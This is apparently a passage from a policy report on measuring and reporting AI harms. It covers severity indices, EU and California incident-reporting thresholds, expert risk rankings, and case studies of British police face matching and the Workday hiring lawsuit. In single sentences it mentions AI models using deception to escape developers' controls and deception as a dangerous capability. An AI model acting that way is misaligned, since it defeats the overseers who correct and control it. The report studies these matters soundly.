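Ranking harms by AIH therefore gives the same order as averaging the ratings. Vei and colleagues make a similar point when they note that AIH and an older measure, the Criticality Index, which is an average of ranks, are linear transformations of each other. Two measures related in this way are bound to correlate, yet Vei and colleagues treat the strong correlation between them as confirmation of their method.

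Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to the 1,498 incidents exported from the tracker in June 2026. For direct harm, malicious content ranked first out of ten types, harm to democracy sixth and physical harm seventh. Physical harm probably ranked low partly because the tracker's "negligible" level includes incidents with no harm of that type. A type of harm that kills people in a few incidents but is absent from the rest will have a low average.

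They wrote their paper mainly to handle the further complication that the tracker rates each harm three times: as a direct result of the incident, as an indirect result, and as something the rater infers from the description. To analyse these ratings together, they used a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once. A Lorenz curve, familiar from studies of income, shows what share of all income the poorest part of a population receives, and the Gini index measures how far that is from equality.

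The calculation for one type of harm has three steps:

1. Make a table with five rows for the severity levels and three columns for the direct, indirect and inferred ratings. Each cell holds the number of incidents.
2. Take every possible combination of rows. For each combination, work out what share of the rows it contains and what share of each column's total.
3. Treat these shares as the coordinates of points, and draw the smallest solid shape that encloses them all. The more unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels, the larger the shape.

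Giudici and colleagues then summarised the unevenness with multidimensional versions of the Gini index. The main version ranked environmental harm first (0.461) and malicious content last (0.359), the reverse of their positions under AIH for direct harm.

The reversal occurs because the index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the levels, regardless of which levels those are. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be about 0.462, whether that rating was negligible or catastrophic. Environmental harm scores almost exactly this because nearly all its ratings are negligible. An earlier version of the tracker, described in MIT's *Harm Severity*, had only one incident with a direct environmental rating above 1. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity, but suggest that it may help identify categories for closer attention.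 A plain count of incidents at each level is safer for that purpose because it needs no assumption about the distances between levels and leaves the few worst cases visible.

### Legal thresholds

Reporting laws replace a graded scale with a single line, and a company must notify the authorities of any incident that crosses it. The EU's AI Act draws the line at a "serious incident", which it defines by four kinds of outcome:

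- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

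California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. Gomez and colleagues identify its two main numerical thresholds as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The law also covers a few specific events, such as when someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the theft leads to injury or damage. An incident can qualify before anyone is hurt if a model uses deception to escape its developer's controls.

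Not all of these duties have practical effect yet:

| Duty | Who must report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules on high-risk systems do not start until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies from 2 August 2025 |
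| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force since January 2026 |

In July 2026, the EU moved the dates for high-risk AI systems by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals attribute the heavy compliance burden to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and the later date applies to AI built into products already covered by safety laws.

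The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but does not list the reporting duty in Article 73 among the postponed provisions. The duty will therefore probably apply to almost no systems until December 2027. For some systems, the delay may be longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market by that date will face the high-risk requirements only after a substantial modification, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

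The overdose would count as a serious incident if EU law classed the assistant as high-risk, which is doubtful for a customer-service tool. The overdose would fall far short of SB 53's threshold of 50 people. The lost discount would not meet either threshold on money alone, but lawyers would have to decide whether treating Spanish speakers differently had breached a fundamental-rights obligation.

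Gomez and colleagues criticise the thresholds in both laws. A developer cannot easily test for "serious harm" to health, because the Act gives no measure of seriousness, and a rights test requires someone to work out every relevant obligation first. They consider California's thresholds clear but very high, and give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but would fall below them. They prefer the EU's rules for financial companies, which use several moderate thresholds, including disruption to more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, an outage of more than 24 hours, and a cost above €100,000.

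### Harm without a single event

Lower thresholds would still miss harms that have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions", meaning continuing, low-severity harms spread over a large population. Their main example comes from OpenAI's 2025 figures, in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused these problems, but if ChatGPT worsened even a small share of them, no single conversation would stand out as the incident to report. The tracker has the same limitation, and MIT acknowledges that a scale for individual incidents cannot capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

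Better detection alone would not solve this. If a continuing harm counts as a reportable incident, it triggers reports constantly and people learn to ignore them. If it doesn't, regulators never hear about the harm. Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which financial companies already use. A bank expects some fraud every month, so it sets a tolerance and investigates when losses exceed it. Similarly, an AI company would report an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm.

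The proposal has three steps. First, companies would agree on definitions, since OpenAI's measure of mental-health risk and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential" overlap but differ. Second, they would monitor continuously instead of relying on occasional research reports. Third, regulators could set tolerances based on a sudden rise above the normal level, a sustained increase, or a fixed limit for one kind of harm.

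Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant normally gives about six wrong doses a month. The chain could set a tolerance of ten, and a month with 14 would trigger a review even if every patient noticed the error in time. But the normal level may itself be unacceptable, and a system that gave six wrong doses every month for ten years would never exceed its tolerance. A fixed limit would help, but someone has to choose it, and Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed definitions and monitoring, developers will in effect set their own baselines. A tolerance set as a rate would also miss increases in harm that come only from growing use.

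The proposal is plausible but untested for AI. Gomez and colleagues worked through ten cases on paper and accept that other assessors might have judged some differently. They also note that only the large developers have enough data to establish what is normal.

### Experts' rankings

Experts can also compare harms, including those that no incident report would capture. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025. They ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

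The experts considered the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each type, they divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. They used the ten-category criteria, with an instruction to go by the highest level if several kinds of harm were possible. One set of answers assumed that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices without adding new AI protections. On that assumption, the five most severe risks were, in order:

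1. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design
2. competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems
3. cyberattacks and weapons
4. centralisation of power
5. false or misleading information

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. When they assumed practical, cost-effective protections, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a 10% chance over five years as "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk.

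These probabilities are hard to take literally. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers do not imply a figure that high, but the total they do imply is unclear. The "catastrophic" category also combines deaths and financial losses, so an event that costs $100 billion can qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues present the numbers as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the criteria could move some risks across the 10% line.

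The ranking comes from averaging ordinal severity levels. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%. A planner who cares most about the worst outcomes would rank dangerous capabilities higher.

The experts' list is very different from the incident record. Competitive dynamics and centralisation of power both belong to MIT's domain of socioeconomic and environmental harms, which contains only 24 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents. The difference arises partly because a race between developers is not a single event that a newspaper can report, and partly because the experts were forecasting. Their ranking is more useful to a government than to a team with one product. Of the top five risks, a pharmacy's chat assistant, for example, is likely to cause only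 false information by itself.

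## Police face matching in Britain

To fill in every field of a scenario, a planner needs a case that outsiders have examined closely, because incident counts and severity ratings contain little information about how a particular harm comes about. British police use of face matching is one such case. A public laboratory measured the software's errors, journalists saw internal documents about how police leaders responded, and inspectors later checked what officers did with the results.

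### How a search works

The Police National Database is an intelligence system shared by all 43 forces in England and Wales, Police Scotland, the National Crime Agency and others. It has included a face search since 2013. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the current software. The searches are retrospective, meaning police run them after an event, whereas live face matching scans people as they walk past a camera.

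A search has five steps:

1. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, known as the probe image. It usually comes from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell camera or social media.
2. The software compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain people.
3. Each comparison produces a similarity score.
4. The software discards every photograph that scores below a set threshold and returns the best of the rest as a ranked candidate list.
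5. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it again and looks for other evidence.

Police must treat the result as intelligence, not as evidence, and must seek corroboration before they act on it.

With a higher threshold, the software returns fewer strangers who merely look similar, but it misses more people who are in the database. The usual measure of false matches is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return at least one candidate.

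A false match puts at risk a person whose custody photograph happens to resemble the probe image, but does no direct harm to the person in the probe image. Some of the people put at risk this way should not be in the custody database. Computer Weekly reported a 2023 estimate by Fraser Sampson, then biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, that the database probably held "several million" images unlawfully.

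### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the software, which is made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets. They then built a test database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

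In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a reference photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the volunteer first in all but three of these searches. In another 3,914 searches, the researchers left the volunteer's photograph out, so any candidate the software returned was wrong.

The laboratory reported both kinds of result at five thresholds. Here they are as expected numbers per 1,000 searches:

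| Searches, per 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person in the database:** correct match returned | 919 | 974 | 990 | 995 | 998 |
| **Person not in the database:** false candidate returned | 0 | 2 | 27 | 131 | 326 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
| Asian | 0 | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
| Black | 0 | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
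| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |

These are counts of searches, and one search can return several false candidates, so the number of people wrongly listed may be higher.

The most widely quoted rates, at a threshold of 0.80, are 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, compared with 0.4% for Black men. By age, it was 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and between 2.2% and 5.2% for younger groups.

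The gap between White subjects and the other two groups is too large to be due to chance, although the difference between Asian and Black subjects is not statistically significant. The exact ratios are unreliable. The standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that a single volunteer accounts for it, so a claim that the software is "100 times worse" for another group rests on very few errors among White subjects. The test included only 60 Black women, and their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

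### Which setting the police use

The Home Office has not published the threshold that police use. It says only that at the "operational setting" the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches where one existed. In the test, the software found 97.4% of true matches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the operational threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower.

The 0.80 threshold is lower than 0.90, at which the laboratory found no false positives, and police may well be using one lower still. A report stored in the AI Incident Database describes the 0.80 results as coming from "a lower setting", which could suggest that police use a stricter one. The Home Office accepts that, at the operational setting, the software is more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

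Real searches also differ from the test in ways that could change all these rates. The real database is about 100 times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a stranger with a similar face. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, unlike many CCTV stills. Custody photographs can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports on a review that found a "sizeable portion" of those taken in Scotland between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face matching.

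The mix of people the police search for also affects who appears as a false candidate, and it can matter more than the software's bias. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the probe images followed national arrest figures. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the false candidates ranked first, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of those candidates. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women's share of these first-ranked false candidates was 37%.

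Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false positives, but the software then found 97.9% of the Asian subjects who were in the database, 91.3% of the White subjects and 86.9% of the Black subjects. A strict setting therefore protects innocent people in all groups but fails to identify more of the Black suspects or missing persons police are looking for.

### A safeguard that lasted a month

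Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct what happened next. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the increase the following month.

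How bad this decision was depends on how many of the matches lost under the stricter setting were correct. If most pointed to the wrong person, the forces had lost very little of value, but if most were correct, real offenders had gone unidentified.

On the test's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven true matches in every 100, which could not by itself explain a fall of three quarters. So either many of the lost matches were wrong, or correct matches score much lower on real police images than they did in the laboratory, and probably both are true. The council could have found out by checking how many of the earlier leads had ended in a confirmed identification, but Wilding and Boffey report no such count.

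The police have a serious argument for a low threshold. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without face matching and typically minutes with it. In one of its examples, the technology helped the force arrest a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. A missed match can leave a violent offender free, while a false candidate does little harm, on this view, because a trained person will look at the photograph and reject it.

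Critics reply that the police chose convenience over people's rights. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face matching, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that false matches also waste police time. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

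Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men. ID Tech, a trade news site, reported that an earlier laboratory test of different software, NEC's NeoFace, had found the same pattern, with no false positives at a strict threshold and an imbalance against Black subjects at looser ones.

There were other options besides a strict threshold and a biased one. Cognitec had newer versions of its software, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes large gains in US government tests since 2018. A force can also stop using a system while it investigates. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live face matching after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

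The police argument is reasonable if officers reliably reject the wrong candidates. The laboratory did not test this because human review was outside its scope.

### What inspectors found

The Home Office responded to the test results by asking the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how forces use these searches. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises them:

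- Some officers placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough other checks.
- Police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.
- The software was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.
- Forces kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The monthly average of about 24,300 searches is close to the Home Office's figure for the Police National Database, so both figures probably describe the same system. If so, the share of searches with a possible match is now higher than the 56% recorded before police briefly used a strict threshold in 2024. Other things may have changed too, but there is no sign in this figure that police have returned to a strict threshold.

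The data protection regulator also audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. It called on police who use face matching to follow them, Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*. The forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

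In 2025 the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face matching and to search any available images before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. That advice is defensible, but more searches produce more false candidates for officers to reject.

### Wrongful arrests

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the Police National Database. This is weak reassurance, because nobody can later trace an arrest to the software if the officer did not record that a search led to the suspect. The council's documents also do not show how many people police questioned after a false match.

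The best-known British complaint involves live matching. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says that cameras misidentified him and police in London detained him for 30 minutes, until he proved who he was. In late 2025 he was suing the Metropolitan Police. A more recent essay by the blogger rawveg, *Facial Recognition and Wrongful Arrest*, opens with police arriving at the door of Alvi Choudhury, 26. A blog post is weak evidence, so a planner should record this case as alleged at most.

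The United States has a longer record of failed reviews. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face matching in recent years. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, describes a woman who spent six months in jail. Her lawsuit alleges that police in North Dakota treated an uncorroborated match as sufficient grounds for arrest.

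Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the department had a rule similar to the British one and treated matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead and ruled that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". If the complaint is accurate, the written rule did not stop a detective from relying on a match without checking it.

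### The new algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and in December 2025 was planning operational tests for early 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, says forces can roll out the new algorithm "from next year", so most searches probably still use the Cognitec software.

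The same announcement describes the new algorithm as "without bias", but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests says that at some settings accuracy is high and performance does not vary significantly between groups. It adds that policing can consider changes to those settings "as a matter of operational policy". The old software also had a setting at which the laboratory found no false positives for any group, and police chose not to keep a strict one. A better algorithm should make the trade-off less severe, but police will still choose the threshold.

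The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also proposes legislation that would give the police specific powers and duties and create an independent oversight body. Police technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A force that broke the rules could face a court injunction. A statutory code of practice would set common standards.

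None of this is law yet. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plans but asks what will go into the legislation and what into the code, and whether the new body will have enough money. For this case, the most important detail is whether the tests will apply to the threshold police use day to day, because a force could otherwise pass a bias test at one setting and run its searches at another.

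### The scenario

The case fills most of the scenario template, though the evidence for its entries varies in strength:

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Face search of the Police National Database | Official description |
| Cause | Design choice: police leaders lower the threshold after forces complain of too few leads | Internal documents |
| Failure | The search lists an innocent person, and an officer treats the resemblance as an identification | Laboratory test for the first part, inspection for the second |
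| Safeguards that should have stopped it | A strict threshold, withdrawn after a month; review by eye and a search for other evidence, sometimes inadequate | Internal documents; inspection |
| Person harmed | Someone with a custody photograph, more often Black or Asian, female or under 42 | Laboratory test |
| Severity | Wrongful arrest, and possibly months in jail | Allegations in US lawsuits |
| Likelihood | Unknown | No published error rate for human review |

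The severity entry fits the MIT scale badly. The scale's second level for human and civil rights starts at restrictions on thousands of people, so six months in jail for one innocent person would probably get the lowest rating. A planner should describe the harm in words as well as rate it.

To estimate how likely police are to pursue an innocent person, a planner would need to know how often reviewers accept a wrong candidate. At a threshold of 0.80 and the test's error rate, about 99 of 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would return someone else. If reviewers wrongly accepted one in 50 of those results, police would pursue about two innocent people, and if they accepted one in five, about 20. At the one-in-five rate, 10,000 such searches for White people would lead police to pursue fewer than one innocent person on average.

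Human review reduces the number of errors but does not necessarily spread them more fairly. If reviewers are equally careful with every face, the errors they miss will show the same disparity as the software's, unless they catch every one. The Home Office is confident that training and manual checks keep the bias out of investigations, but this would require a level of accuracy that nobody has publicly demonstrated. The task is also hard, because the software has picked out the faces most like the suspect's from 19 million photographs. The second reviewer sees a candidate whom a colleague has already approved, and people can also defer to software, as recruiters did in experiments with biased hiring advice.

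A force could measure its reviewers' error rate by mixing searches with known answers into their ordinary work. It could then set the threshold based on how many wrong candidates its staff can reliably reject.

An ordinary list of technical faults would miss the cause in this scenario, because the strict threshold worked as intended. It became unpopular because officers noticed the loss of leads within weeks, while the people it spared from false matches never knew they had benefited. Any safeguard that reduces a system's output is likely to meet the same pressure, so a threat model should include its removal as a foreseeable event. The model should specify who can weaken the safeguard and what evidence they need, and require them to tell the regulator first.

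## Automated screening of job applicants

Mobley v. Workday is a closely watched US lawsuit over AI features in Workday's recruiting software, which screens job applicants. Applicants claim that these features disadvantage people who are over 40, Black, female or disabled. Workday says the claims are false. The case is still in court, and no court has found that the software discriminated against anyone. Workday's own bias tests are confidential, unlike the laboratory test behind the face-matching scenario, which is public.

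Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed the suit in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and was rejected every time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he received rejection emails outside business hours and within an hour of applying.

### The three features

Employers use Workday's platform to collect and process applications through their own websites. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers.

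The first disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills named in a job posting and in the applicant's documents, then measures how well they match. The employer sees the result as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job. Fetch searches past applicants and suggests some of them to recruiters for open jobs, so those it leaves out will not receive a rejection.

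Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024. Each employer chooses whether to turn the features on, and some do not. Baltimore's city government said it uses Workday without AI résumé screening (Marbella, 2026, *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*).

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, so that it learns to favour applicants who resemble those staff. Workday disputes this and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if so, the technology could still be biased, because other details on a résumé can indicate a protected trait. Mobley's résumé, for example, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Another plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argues that software can penalise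 applicants for gaps in their work history caused by medical leave and treatment.

### What the judge has decided

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in July 2024 but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She found it plausible that Workday's software had automatically rejected Mobley for reasons other than his qualifications, given the number and timing of the rejections and his allegations of biased training data.

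A rejection at two in the morning suggests automation, but it doesn't show that Workday's software set the criteria. The employer may have automated a simple rule of its own, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence. Lin has said that Workday would not be liable if its software, like a spreadsheet, only applied criteria that the employer had chosen.

In May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which people must choose to join. It is open to applicants aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and meet three conditions:

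1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit. At this stage the plaintiffs only had to make plausible allegations, and the main effect of the decision was that other applicants would be told about the case. The number who joined is therefore a count of people who believe the software may have harmed them.

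In June 2026, Judge Lin let the plaintiffs use California's employment discrimination law even though some of them live elsewhere. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and operates the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, a company can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is also liable. Lin also let the disability claim based on medical leave proceed. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

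None of these rulings decided whether the tools are biased, but a reader of an incident database could easily think that they did. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026) describes the June ruling as "highlighting ongoing harm caused by algorithmic bias in hiring processes". A planner who copied that sentence into a threat model would be presenting an allegation as an established fact.

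### Workday's defence

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse a separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, that each customer configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

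Two of its points concern the evidence of bias. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is a serious gap in an age discrimination case.

The other point is less persuasive. Workday says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But the 2024 figures work out at about one offer for every 13 applications, so a list of rejections would look much the same with or without a biased tool. Bias would show up as a difference in success rates, which can't be calculated from rejections alone.

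Who makes the decision also matters less than Workday suggests if recruiters rely heavily on the grades. Suppose a tool grades 30 of 100 younger applicants as "strong" but only 20 of 100 equally qualified older ones. The effect on interviews depends on what recruiters do next:

| Recruiters interview | Younger applicants interviewed | Older applicants interviewed | Older rate ÷ younger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
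| Only those graded "strong" | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 90% of the "strong" and 10% of the rest | 34 | 26 | 0.76 |
| 60% of the "strong" and 40% of the rest | 46 | 44 | 0.96 |

Workday is right that its customers can reduce the effect of a biased grade, but to do so they have to override the tool's grades often. Recruiters with hundreds of applications to read can save time by accepting the grades instead.

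The law may hold both employers and software vendors responsible. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut cannot use their reliance on an automated tool as a defence against a discrimination claim.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths test

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking selection method passes members of one group at a markedly lower rate than another, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of such a claim under the main US law on race and sex discrimination at work. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then,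 the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

A common first check is the four-fifths test, from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's pass rate with that of the group that did best, and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. For example:

| | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate |
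|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Group B | 150 | 30 | 20% |

The ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, so the method fails the test. Group B would have needed 36 passes to reach 0.8.

The test is easy to apply but crude, because it ignores the number of applicants. With a tenth as many applicants (6 of 20 against 3 of 15), the ratio is still 0.67, but one more pass in Group B would raise it to 0.89. Pass rates of 30% and 25% give a ratio of 0.83, which is acceptable under the test. Yet if each group had 100,000 applicants, 5,000 fewer people in the second group would pass, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

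Disparities can also build up over several stages. If an AI tool and a later interview each have a ratio of 0.85, each passes on its own, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.72.

The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age, so the test was not designed for the age claim that the 15,000 applicants joined. Under the age discrimination law, the applicants must show a "significant" disparate impact, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity.

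The guidelines may soon disappear. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government, concluded in June 2026 that they are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, an employer should only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. If courts agreed, race and sex claims against a skills-matching tool would become much harder to win, because comparing skills with a job posting has an obvious business purpose.

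The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, plans to rescind at least part of the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers could still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines.

### Changing one detail on a résumé

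A low ratio does not show why one group did worse. Its members may have had less relevant experience or applied for more competitive jobs. A paired-résumé audit rules out these explanations. The auditor makes two copies of a résumé that differ in only one signal, such as a name associated with a particular ethnic group, and runs both through the same tool for the same job. Because the qualifications are identical, any consistent difference must come from the signal.

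Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. The tool gives both copies the same grade in 900 pairs, favours one name in 70 and favours the other in 30. The name therefore usually makes no difference, but when it does, the tool tends to favour the first of the two, and a split of 70 to 30 is very unlikely to arise by chance. The net advantage to that name is four pairs in every 100.

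The result applies only to the tool, job and signal that the auditor tested. Another model, or the same model with different instructions, could favour the other name, so an audit of a general-purpose language model is weak evidence about a commercial product built on it. An auditor who changes only the name will miss a bias against career gaps.

Age discrimination is especially difficult to test for. A 55-year-old's résumé normally shows more years of work than a 30-year-old's, so changing only the graduation date produces an implausible document. Changing the work history as well would alter the applicant's qualifications. An auditor can leave early jobs off both copies and vary only the graduation date, but then the audit does not test how the tool treats a long career.

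Simple rules are much easier to expose. In a case settled in 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that iTutorGroup had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that this required no AI, because the software already had each applicant's date of birth. A rejected applicant could test for such a rule by applying again with a later birth date. A graded match between skills and a job posting is harder to test, because many details affect the grade and the applicant never sees it.

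### One vendor, many employers

An applicant turned down by a prejudiced recruiter can try another company. This is less useful if both companies screen with the same tool.

Suppose someone applies for 20 jobs and has a 10% chance of passing the first screening for each. If the decisions are independent, the chance of passing at least one is about 88%. If all 20 employers follow the same tool and it gives the applicant the same grade every time, the chance remains 10%. Real cases fall in between, because Workday's tools compare each application with the posting for that job and customers configure the tools differently.

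On the plaintiffs' own theory, the tool learns from each employer's staff, so it may favour different people at different companies. Workday argues that this rules out any common policy. Lin replied that statistics can show that a policy causes harm overall even if it causes none in some places. She compared the case to a national company whose promotion system disadvantages women overall but not in every region. That reasoning is sound for deciding whether to hear the claims together, but someone still has to produce statistics showing whether the tool has such an overall effect.

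### Why applicants rarely find out

A rejected applicant usually doesn't see a grade, and cannot tell whether the employer turned on an AI feature or how other applicants fared. By Workday's count, more than four-fifths of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had not enabled any of the disputed features. If that count is right, even people who went to court over AI screening mostly could not tell where it had happened.

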